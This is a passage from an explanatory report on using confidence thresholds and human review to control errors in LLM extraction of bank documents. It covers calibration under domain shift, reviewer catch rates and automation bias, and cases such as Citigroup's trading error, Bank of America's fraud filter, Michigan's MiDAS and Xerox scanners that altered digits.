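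### How much of the fall comes from lower accuracy?

The LLM gave more wrong answers and the scores also shifted. Alves and Vermeersch write that their data do not separate the two effects, but their published rates allow a rough estimate. On familiar data, the gate accepted 76.1% of correct answers and 17.9% of wrong ones. If A is the LLM's accuracy and these two rates stay the same, then:

precision = 0.761A / [0.761A + 0.179(1 − A)]

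At 81% accuracy, this gives 0.95, which matches the test. At 65%, it gives 0.89, close to the observed 0.88. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 answers. The last column is approximate because it uses rounded results.

| | Familiar data | Lower accuracy, same acceptance rates | Observed on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8,100 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Wrong answers | 1,900 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
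| Accepted and correct | 6,164 | 4,947 | 4,100 |
| Accepted and wrong | 340 | 627 | 560 |
| Precision | 94.8% | 88.8% | 88% |
| Coverage | 65% | 56% | 47% |

Lower accuracy alone could therefore explain nearly all of the fall in precision, but only about half of the fall in coverage. The rest comes from a change in the scores. On unfamiliar data, the gate accepted 63% of correct answers instead of 76%, and about 16% of wrong ones instead of 18%. These two changes almost cancelled out in the precision figure, so someone who checked only precision would conclude that the scores had barely changed.

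In the loan example, the gate accepts 62.8% of correct fields and 6% of wrong ones. If the LLM's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and those rates stay the same, the gate accepts 5,716 fields, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate among accepted fields rises from 0.5% to 1.05%, which exceeds a 1% error budget even though the gate separates correct fields from wrong ones as well as before.

### Confidence scores on financial charts and documents

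*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well confidence scores transfer to finance. The researchers, from Michigan State University and JPMorgan, compared seven scoring methods on five open vision-language models. Three methods use only the model's outputs. The other four are probes trained on questions about ordinary photographs, with no financial examples, so the study is a strict test of transfer.

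The table gives the range across the seven methods for the five models combined. It also gives the largest share of questions that any single model could automate, based on the three methods with published results for each model.

| Test | Answers correct | Calibration error, in percentage points | Mistakes made with confidence above 0.8 | Most automated at 5% budget | At 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
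| FinMME (mixed financial figures) | 41.8% | 8.6–50.1 | 4–87% | 10.5% | 31.2% |
| FinChart-Bench (charts) | 60.8% | 4.3–34.8 | 6–94% | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| MME-Finance, English documents | 44.8% | 12.4–49.1 | 3.5–91% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| MME-Finance, Chinese documents | 34.5% | 13.7–58.1 | 1–89% | 0% | 43.7% |

Self-Probing, in which the model assesses its own answer, had all the worst results for confident mistakes. It gave 87% to 94% of its mistakes a confidence above 0.8. For BICR and InternalInspector, the two best-calibrated probes, the share was 0.7% to 12%. A bank that set its threshold at 0.8 without local testing would have been much safer with either of these probes than with Self-Probing.

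When a bank sets its threshold on measured accuracy, how well a score ranks answers matters more than how well it is calibrated. Results from Khanmohammadi and colleagues show this, although they conclude that only a calibrated score can support a threshold. On English documents at the 20% budget, the best-calibrated method, InternalInspector, could automate 27.7% of the questions for the model Qwen3-VL. P(True), a poorly calibrated method in which the model judges whether its answer is true, could automate 52.8%.

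The highest figure, 94.4% of chart questions, is mostly due to the model's accuracy. Qwen3-VL answered 76.5% of them correctly, so even a perfect confidence score could have automated only 95.6% at that budget. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the best available AUROC also tended to rise with accuracy. On an unfamiliar task, the model can therefore make more mistakes while the confidence score becomes worse at detecting them.

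The researchers also tried one shared threshold for all five models. With that threshold, InternalInspector could automate only 1% of the chart questions at the 20% budget, compared with 94.4% for Qwen3-VL with its own threshold. This is a strong reason for a bank to choose a new threshold when it replaces its LLM, even if the scoring method stays the same.

The English and Chinese tests use the same kinds of task, so comparing them is useful for a bank that adds a language. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen3-VL, from 57.9% in English to 56.8% in Chinese, but it fell from 28.3% to 6.9% for LLaVA-NeXT. The AUROC of P(True) for all five models combined rose from 0.737 to 0.774, although it fell within four of them. The combined figure didn't show this because it mixed models of very different accuracy. A bank that adds a language should test the model it uses separately in each language.

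The researchers also replaced each chart with a random image and looked for cases where the first piece of the model's answer did not change, a sign that the model had ignored the chart. On FinMME, only 42% of the original answers in these cases were correct. Average confidence was 0.91 for Self-Probing and 0.72 for P(True), but 0.49 for BICR, whose training included blanked-out images. A probe like BICR could help with documents the LLM hasn't really read, but it would not detect a forged payslip that the LLM read correctly.

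The models were small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably read the charts and documents much better, so the automation shares are a poor guide to what a bank could achieve now. The shares are also optimistic for the models tested, because the thresholds were set on the same questions used to measure the error rate.

No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a gate's calibration on a benchmark with its calibration on a financial firm's live documents. The JPMorgan and OCBC researchers both published results on public data. Until a firm publishes such a comparison, a bank can't estimate from the literature how much its own gate's calibration will worsen after launch.

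### The best score can change too

A bank that compares several confidence scores on familiar documents may choose one that works badly on other kinds of documents. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested it on other filings, on financial news and on tweets about general topics. The table shows the AUROC of three scores.

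| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the extracted name only | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The probability of the whole output was the best score on filings but the worst on news and tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because most of the output was formatting, such as brackets and labels, which the LLM could predict with near certainty on any text. The average score on tweets therefore stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers. Agreement across samples lost little AUROC, but the answers with the most agreement were no longer the most accurate on news and tweets.

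On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an extraction error, but among the 40% with the highest scores, fewer than 2% did. On news, 58.8% of sentences contained an error, and a gate that accepted only a small share of them could cut that rate to between 15% and 25%. On tweets, about 95% did, and no score could be used to pick out a useful group of reliable sentences. The LLM had only half a billion parameters, so a bank's LLM should do much better on all three. But the difference between types of text would still be a concern for a bank that built a gate for loan agreements and then used it on customers' emails.

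### Which remedies help?

Labelling local data is the most useful first step, because it shows whether the bank can meet its error budget at all. As with the OCBC gate, the LLM's accuracy limits coverage even if the confidence score is perfect. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, expresses this limit as the minimum share of outputs that must be reviewed. On the six unfamiliar datasets, with 35% errors and a 5% budget, the minimum is 31.6%. With the probe, the bank would have to review 79.3%.

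Kotte also applied thresholds tested on one dataset to another where the LLM's error rate exceeded the budget. The gate exceeded the budget in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each known outcome didn't fix this, although it helped when the data changed gradually.

Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept errors broadly in line with their targets on another. The two collections were probably more alike than a bank's old and new documents would be after a change of product or country. Without labelled examples from the new documents, a bank can't tell whether its threshold still works.

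Jin and colleagues note that banks already have to check samples of processed items, including those that went through without review. These checks can supply new labels continuously.

Recalibrating corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low on new documents. Kumar applied a confidence score trained on invoices to 828 fields from shop receipts. AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, and the scores differed from actual accuracy by 0.237 on average. Recalibrating on receipts cut that gap to 0.025 and, as expected, left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.854.

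Kumar suggests that about 165 local labels are enough. However, he used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. With 828 fields, that means fitting on about 660 and testing on about 165, so a bank should probably plan for about 660 labels.

A bank also has to reset its threshold after recalibrating. With Kumar's original scores, 95.4% of the receipt fields that passed a threshold of 0.5 were correct. Recalibration made the scores better estimates of the chance that a field was correct, but it also raised most of them, so nearly every field passed the same threshold. Only 89.9% of the fields that passed were then correct, barely better than the 88.6% for all receipt fields.

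Recalibration methods also differ in how well they work when the data later changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests methods that calibrate scores using agreement between answers instead of labels. One variant was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when applied to a different set of mathematics problems.

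**Setting a separate threshold for each document type** protects a bank when the mix of documents changes. If the accepted fields from each type meet a 1% limit, any mixture of them does too. The bank needs enough labels for each type, and the method does not protect against types the bank has never tested.

In Gurram's tests, finer groups didn't always increase coverage. He grouped receipt fields by how clearly the system could locate each value in the text, and gave each group its own threshold. This worked better than a single threshold when Claude Sonnet 5 read the receipts, but not when Claude Haiku 4.5 or a Qwen model read them. A single threshold did better on document collections where the LLM was more accurate. A bank should therefore choose groups because their error rates differ or their errors have different costs, and recheck them when it changes its LLM.

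**Reweighting the calibration set** gives more weight to past examples that resemble the new documents. Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration fields include 900 from English payslips, with two errors, and 100 from Polish payslips, with four errors. The overall error rate is 0.6%. If the bank expects 40% of accepted fields to be Polish, the reweighted estimate is 0.6 × 0.22% + 0.4 × 4%, or about 1.7%. The bank can therefore anticipate the higher error rate before the mix of documents changes. But the estimate depends heavily on the 100 Polish fields, and the reweighted set provides only about as much statistical information as 500 equally weighted fields.

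The groups are rarely so clear for an LLM's prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that weights calibration examples by how close they are in meaning to the new prompts. On multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar subjects, its sets of possible answers included the right one more often than standard sets did. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method keeps the accepted error rate within a budget. Reweighting also can't help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new documents.

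**Rejecting unfamiliar inputs** before they reach the gate may not help much. Zheng and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it. Saeed and colleagues measured how far new texts, including customer requests to a bank and tweets about financial news, were from familiar ones. This distance was almost useless for predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, while some familiar-looking ones got confident wrong answers. Sending unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold also made little difference.

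Saeed and colleagues set one threshold using familiar data and another using two practice datasets that stood in for future changes. With the larger model and a 10% budget, their original design exceeded the budget in 6 of 27 tests. A simpler rule, which applied the stricter of the two thresholds to every input, reduced this to 2 but lowered average coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this improvement only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data. With a 5% budget, their design accepted almost nothing.

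Unfamiliarity may be a better warning sign for scanned documents, where a new layout can directly cause the LLM to take a value from the wrong place. Jin and colleagues expect truly new templates to be rare in a bank, so sending all of them to a person should add little work. But this rule won't catch new mistakes the LLM makes on familiar templates, such as after a model update.

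## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In a 2025 experiment, people who checked extracted values against a page caught 82% of copying errors, such as wrong digits, but only 31% of values that broke a definition they had been given. A bank that assumes its reviewers catch everything will underestimate how many errors leave its pipeline.

In the loan example, the gate accepts 30 wrong fields a day and sends another 470 to reviewers. The table shows how many errors remain at different catch rates.

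| Share of errors reviewers catch | Missed in review | Accepted by the gate | Total, as a share of 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 0.30% |
| 90% | 47 | 30 | 0.77% |
| 80% | 94 | 30 | 1.24% |
| 50% | 235 | 30 | 2.65% |

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, three-quarters of the errors that remain are ones a reviewer missed. Raising the catch rate to 90% would remove 47 errors a day, which is more than a confidence threshold that accepted no errors would remove.

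### Automation bias and the low-prevalence effect

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's answer. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a salary that the LLM misread. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. If the software highlights a doubtful date, the reviewer may fix the date and overlook a wrong account number next to it.

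The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss errors more often when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, which finds that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as the monitoring period gets longer. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that human-in-the-loop monitoring of LLMs in finance fails for this reason. He also points out that as systems improve, failures become rarer and therefore harder to monitor.

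In the loan example, about one in 8.5 reviewed fields is wrong. If a better LLM made a tenth as many errors and the gate still sent 4,000 fields to review, about one in 85 would be wrong. At a minute per field, a reviewer would typically work for well over an hour between errors. Total errors would still fall sharply, but the catch rate measured with the old LLM might no longer hold.

### An experiment with extracted values

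Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task much like checking a bank's extracted fields. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, planting errors like those LLMs had made on similar tables. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

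| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Value that broke a definition rule | 31% |

The same differences could arise with payslips. Taking net pay instead of gross pay resembles taking a value from the wrong category. Counting a one-off bonus as regular income breaks a definition, and a reviewer can't spot that just by matching the number to the page. If a bank's errors were split evenly between these two types, catch rates like those in the experiment would average 54%, and reviewers would miss 216 of the 470 errors.

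Participants also rejected correct values. In one table, only 21% accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

Some remedies had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, although it was only £0.75. Showing participants three wrong values at the start did not make them more alert afterwards. Participants who had to type the right value whenever they rejected one missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

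These rates may not match those of bank staff. The participants were online workers who had a short tutorial, and trained reviewers should know the definitions better. But more than half of the measured tables contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people find rare errors.

### Do experts do better?

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

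In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to switch to the other side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

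Expert review can also give a misleading count of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the faulty notes. Still, a bank could badly misjudge how many errors its LLM makes if it treats its reviewers' corrections as a full count.

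Asking the LLM about its answer is not a reliable check either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who questioned an LLM before choosing between two possible answers were more accurate than the LLM alone. When the LLM was wrong, people did better if they had seen arguments for both answers. A comparable aid for a payslip would show both the gross and net figures on the page and ask which one the loan system needs.

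### Making errors easier to catch

A bank can ask reviewers to enter a value before they see the LLM's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. Entering a value first also removes the incentive that Beck and colleagues observed, because reviewers have to type a value whether or not the LLM was right. The software can then compare the two values and send disagreements to someone else.

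The drawbacks are cost and typing mistakes, so this method suits account numbers better than street names. It also fails if the reviewer abandons a correct entry when the LLM disagrees, as the pathologists sometimes did. Whoever settles the disagreement should therefore see both values without knowing which came from the LLM.

For ordinary fields, the bank can make checking easier. Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the exact text on the page, its location, any conversion the software applied and the results of consistency checks. The reviewer can then see, for example, that the LLM read the digits of an amount correctly but the software lost the minus sign.

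### Citigroup's 711 warnings

People can ignore warnings even when large sums are at stake. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index and prepared orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

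The trader checked the size of the order in a field that should have shown its total value. A price feed was unavailable, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 of them were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. The trader then clicked "OK" in another box to confirm the remaining $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

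Other controls stopped most of these orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen and cancelled the remaining orders about 15 minutes after the entry. Several European share indices fell briefly, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

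The people monitoring the trades did not help in time. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the first pop-up. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A separate team did not see most of the alerts it should have, because its software had filtered them out. It sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

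Although this case did not involve an LLM and the trader was checking their own entry, a screen for reviewing LLM output can also have one button that dismisses hundreds of warnings, or a check that happens to show the number the reviewer expects. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. For critical fields, a bank should set similar limits that a single reviewer can't override. For example, it could require a second person to approve any extracted salary that is at least ten times the applicant's last recorded one.

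### When two people miss the same error

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error before a third noticed it 90 minutes after posting, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), which cites the Financial Times. *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (Reuters, 2025) adds that the second employee was responsible for checking the transaction. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any payment. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 in 2023.

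A second reviewer usually adds less protection than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates suggests. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss 4%, or about 19 of the 470 errors in the loan example. But suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Each still catches 80% on average, but together they now miss 6.25%, or about 29 errors. They will miss even more if the second reviewer assumes the first has checked properly.

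### Four outcomes to count

Lonkar proposes recording four review outcomes so a bank can measure how well human oversight works instead of assuming that it does. The table shows these outcomes for the 4,000 reviewed fields in the loan example, using invented results.

| Outcome | Fields | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM error corrected | 376 | 80% of the 470 wrong values |
| LLM error accepted | 85 | 18% of the 470 wrong values |
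| Correct value wrongly changed | 18 | 0.5% of the 3,530 correct values |
| Case left unresolved | 20 | 0.5% of all 4,000 values |

The reviewers correctly confirmed the other 3,501 values. A reviewer may also notice an error but replace it with another wrong value. The bank should count these cases with the accepted errors because a wrong value still goes into the loan system.

The bank's ordinary records would show that reviewers changed 394 values, but not that 18 of the changes were wrong or that 85 errors remained. If reviewers became careless and changed only 250 values, a manager might conclude that the LLM had improved. To distinguish careless reviewing from a better LLM, the bank needs fields whose correct values it already knows.

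### Planting known errors in the queue

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding test items to the review queue. It takes copies of past documents with verified values, changes some of the values and mixes the copies in with live work. The software records what the reviewer does and keeps the test items out of the loan system. The bank should also include unchanged copies to measure how often reviewers alter correct values.

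About 250 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Planting 25 a day takes ten working days. The bank needs roughly 250 for each type of error it wants to measure separately. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that it should at least separate copying errors from errors about definitions.

The planted errors should resemble the LLM's real ones, because reviewers will easily catch implausible values such as a salary of $9 billion. Lonkar suggests testing reviewers on a sample of actual machine errors. The bank should find these through independent checks rather than from the reviewers' past corrections, which include only errors that someone noticed. It should also plant few errors, because a queue full of them would hide the low-prevalence effect and make reviewers look better than they are.

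Alternatively, two people can check the same fields without seeing each other's work. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 28 of the second's 35, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found about 80% of all the errors, the fields probably contain about 50, including three that neither reviewer found. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors. Planted errors can help reveal whether they do.

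The measured catch rate can then replace the assumed 80% in the cost rule for choosing a threshold.

### Which answers should reviewers see first?

When reviewers can check only a fixed share of outputs, the bank can send them those with the lowest confidence scores first. Wang (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* on roughly 6,100 calculation questions about company filings. The table shows the share of errors by the open model Qwen3-8B that would reach a reviewer. The model answered 69.9% of the questions correctly. The last column is calculated from Wang's rounded results.

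| Answers reviewed | Errors reached, random order | Errors reached, model's own true/false judgement | Errors reached, probe on hidden states | Unreviewed answers still wrong, with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% | About 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 45% | About 21% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 58% | About 18% |

For the same amount of review, the probe sent more errors to reviewers than the model's own judgement did. The difference was larger for confident errors, meaning wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight further attempts. At the 20% review budget, the probe sent 40% of these to reviewers, compared with 23% for the model's own judgement. However, for Llama-3.1-8B, the probe sent reviewers no more errors overall than a combination of scores from the model's output did.

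A review budget caps how many answers people review but not the error rate among the rest. Even if reviewers checked 30% of answers, nearly one in five of the others would still be wrong, so no bank could release them. Wang measured only which answers would reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognised 80% of the errors they saw, the share of errors caught at the 20% budget would fall from 45% to 36%. The models were small, and a probe trained on one set of financial questions worked less well on another.

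In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to score an LLM's answers and sort them into three tiers. This model doesn't need the LLM's hidden states. The researchers simulated a financial analysis service with 1,930 answers to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

| Tier | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 30% | 95.3% |
| Verify | 11% | 72.9% |
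| Unreliable | 59% | 12.1% |

The reliable tier contained 571 answers, of which 27 were wrong. The lowest-scoring half of all answers contained 83% of the errors. It could have contained at most about 89%, because the LLMs made more errors than there were answers in that half.

The result may be optimistic. The nine question sets used in the simulation supplied only 905 answers to the paper's held-out test set, so more than half of the simulation's 1,930 answers must have come from outside that set, possibly from the scorer's training data. In another test, on held-out answers from three LLMs, only 88% to 90% of the top-tier answers were correct.

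The study also doesn't show how the system compares with people, because Hayes and colleagues assumed that a junior analyst would be 75% accurate and did not test any. They also assumed the review costs they used to project a saving of 38%. If junior analysts were 75% accurate, asking them to redo the answers in the middle tier would hardly help, since 72.9% of those were already correct.

### Could reviewing everything be worse?

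If a bank has a fixed number of reviewers, having them check every field can leave more errors than having them check only the fields a gate sends them, because each field gets less attention. In the loan example, eight reviewers working seven hours a day have 20 seconds for each of 10,000 fields, or 50 seconds for each of the 4,000 that the gate sends them. The table assumes that they catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 0.5% of correct values at either pace.

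| | Review everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed by reviewers | 100 | 94 |
| Errors accepted by the gate | 0 | 30 |
| Correct values wrongly changed | 48 | 18 |
| Total errors remaining | 148 | 142 |

At the same catch rate, the gate does slightly better because reviewers have fewer chances to change correct values to wrong ones. If they never made that mistake, reviewing everything would leave 100 errors and the gate 124. But reviewing everything would lose that advantage if the extra workload cut the catch rate from 80% to 75%. This is plausible, because reviewers would spend less time on each check and a smaller share of the fields would be wrong.

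This argument is weaker for critical fields, because nobody checks the 30 errors that pass the gate. A bank could have people check every account number and use the gate for the other fields. Reviewers would still have much more time per field than under full review.

The argument also assumes that the bank can't hire more reviewers and that the gate's accepted error rate is really 0.5%. There is little direct evidence on how quickly catch rates fall as workload rises in a bank's queue. A bank can measure this before it launches a gate by planting the same kinds of errors during two weeks of full review and two weeks of gated review, then comparing the catch rates.

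## What has gone wrong when automated processing ran without enough review?

In six documented cases, automated processing cut people off from their money, led to false fraud accusations, caused a bank to refuse help to borrowers who then lost their homes, changed numbers on scanned pages, or left millions of payments unmonitored. A confidence gate could have prevented some of the harm in one case, but it would have missed most of the faults.

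Whether a confidence threshold helps depends on where the fault lies. In a low-confidence error, there are signs of doubt, such as a blurred digit, that can lower the score. In a confident error, all the evidence the system has supports the wrong answer, so the score stays high. Other faults lie outside the model, such as data that never arrive, a wrong formula applied to a correct value, or too drastic a response to a warning.

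| Case | How long it lasted | Fault | Could a gate have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's fraud filter | Over 8 months | Denied claims on weak evidence | Partly, if staff had reviewed the doubtful claims |
| Michigan's MiDAS system | About 22 months | Relied on misleading wage figures | Only with better evidence |
| Xerox scanners | 8 years | Changed digits in the page image | Rarely |
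| Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool | 8 years | Overstated legal fees | No |
| Wells Fargo's account freezes | About 5 years or more | Froze whole accounts over one deposit | Only by reducing false alarms |
| Metro Bank's payment monitoring | Over 3 years for the main fault | Never received some of the data | No |

None of these systems was an LLM, but a bank that uses one still needs scanners, data feeds, formulas and rules for acting on the results, and any of them can fail in the same way.

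### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states through prepaid debit cards. When cardholders reported withdrawals they had not made, the bank had to investigate. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, staff could at first compare the location of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home, watch cash machine footage or contact the cardholder.

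Claims surged in the summer of 2020. From September 28, the bank ran them through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, investigated no further, and in most cases froze the account. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that finding fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, before launch that the filter would deny some valid claims.

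The bank relied on the filter alone until June 8, 2021. The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims from people the bank wrongly turned down this way. Cardholders lost access to their benefits for weeks or months, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. In California, the bank generally told them to prove their identity again to the state agency, which had been resolving only 1% of incoming calls that August. The bank also applied the filter to old claims and took back the money on more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and paid.

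The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and ordered it to compensate the cardholders. The OCC fined it another $125 million, partly for unsafe or unsound practices, a legal ground examiners can still use under SR 26-2. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

A gate could have helped here because evidence was available that might have cast doubt on a denial. The two penalties come to almost $1,200 for each wrongly denied claim. If an investigation cost $50, an assumed figure, then under the cost rule for choosing a threshold, the bank should have denied a claim automatically only if it was at least 96% likely to be invalid. This estimate is rough because it leaves out compensation and the harm to cardholders, and because the penalties also covered other failings, such as long waits on the telephone.

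Even a 96% threshold would not have been enough, because US law requires a bank to conduct a reasonable investigation before denying such a claim. The CFPB's order also prohibits the bank from denying these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter. A lawful gate could have paid the clearest claims automatically and sent the others to staff. That would have shortened the queue, but the bank would still have needed enough investigators for the rest.

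### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013, the Michigan unemployment agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could find people guilty of benefit fraud and penalize them without any staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reports that it stopped this in August 2015 and that only trained staff have made such findings since. Although MiDAS was not a bank system, it is a useful case because the state later rechecked tens of thousands of its decisions.

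The recheck covered findings that nobody had appealed. The Small Business Association of Michigan gives the final results.

| Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan's fraud findings concerned 49,910 people. An earlier Associated Press report (2017) put the error rate at 93%, but only for a first batch of 22,427 automatic findings. The state reviewed that batch at the request of a member of Congress who had drawn attention to the wrongly accused workers. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) puts the refunds at more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued the agency for violating their right to due process, and the case reached the Michigan Supreme Court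 as *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

With an error rate this high, the agency could have discovered the problem almost immediately by having someone independently check a few findings before it collected any money. If 85% of findings are wrong, a random sample of three has a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong one.

Investigators did not solve the problem. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, it had originally averaged the person's quarterly wages. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming benefits. An investigator who sees only the average can't spot the mistake, and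 an underwriter who sees only a misread salary would have the same problem.

The difference between 85% and 44% therefore doesn't measure how much human review helps. The agency may also have sent investigators different kinds of cases from those MiDAS decided alone.

A confidence score based on the same wage data would probably have been high for many of these findings, because the wages were real and the arithmetic was correct. An LLM pipeline could make a similar mistake by reading an annual salary correctly from a contract and dividing it by 12, even though the applicant started work in October. To catch this, the bank needs evidence of when the applicant worked, such as dated payslips, or must ask them.

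### The scanners that changed numbers

In July 2013, a scanned building plan listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. Kriesel and his colleagues traced the mistake to their Xerox scanner (*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*). The scanner had also changed a 65 to an 85 in a table of costs, which they noticed because the figures in such tables normally appear in ascending order.

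To save space, the scanner's software cut each page image into small pieces, grouped those that looked alike and stored one piece for each group. If it wrongly grouped a 6 with the 8s, the scan showed a clean 8 instead. The error was in the page image itself, not in optical character recognition, which Kriesel had switched off.

The bug that let Xerox scanners swap characters was eight years old, and reseller data suggested that hundreds of thousands of the affected models were in use. Xerox's support staff did not know about it. The company then told customers that the factory settings were safe, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at the recommended compression level and a higher resolution than Xerox advised. Xerox confirmed the bug on August 12 and released the first patches ten days later. Nobody knows how many documents the machines altered or how much damage this caused.

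Suppose such a scanner changes the gross pay on a payslip from €1,600 to €1,800. The LLM reads €1,800, which is what the image shows. Character recognition and a second LLM return the same value, the print is sharp, and the figure is in the usual place, so even a combined score like OCBC's would probably be high. A reviewer who compared the value with the scan would also approve it.

Checks on content have a better chance of catching a fault like this one. If the gross pay changes but the deductions and net pay don't, the figures no longer add up. The check digits in an international bank account number catch any single wrong digit. These rules added little in the OCBC tests, but they would be among the few automatic defences against such a fault. They don't help with a figure that stands alone, such as a contract's interest rate.

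Repeating a step can reveal an error only if that step introduced the error and the result varies between runs. One of Kriesel's machines made the same substitutions every time, while another produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. Scanning the page again could therefore reveal the second machine's errors but not the first's. Having an LLM read the stored image five times would reveal neither. The bank needs the paper original or a separate record from the employer to check against, so it should keep the paper at least until it has tested the scanner.

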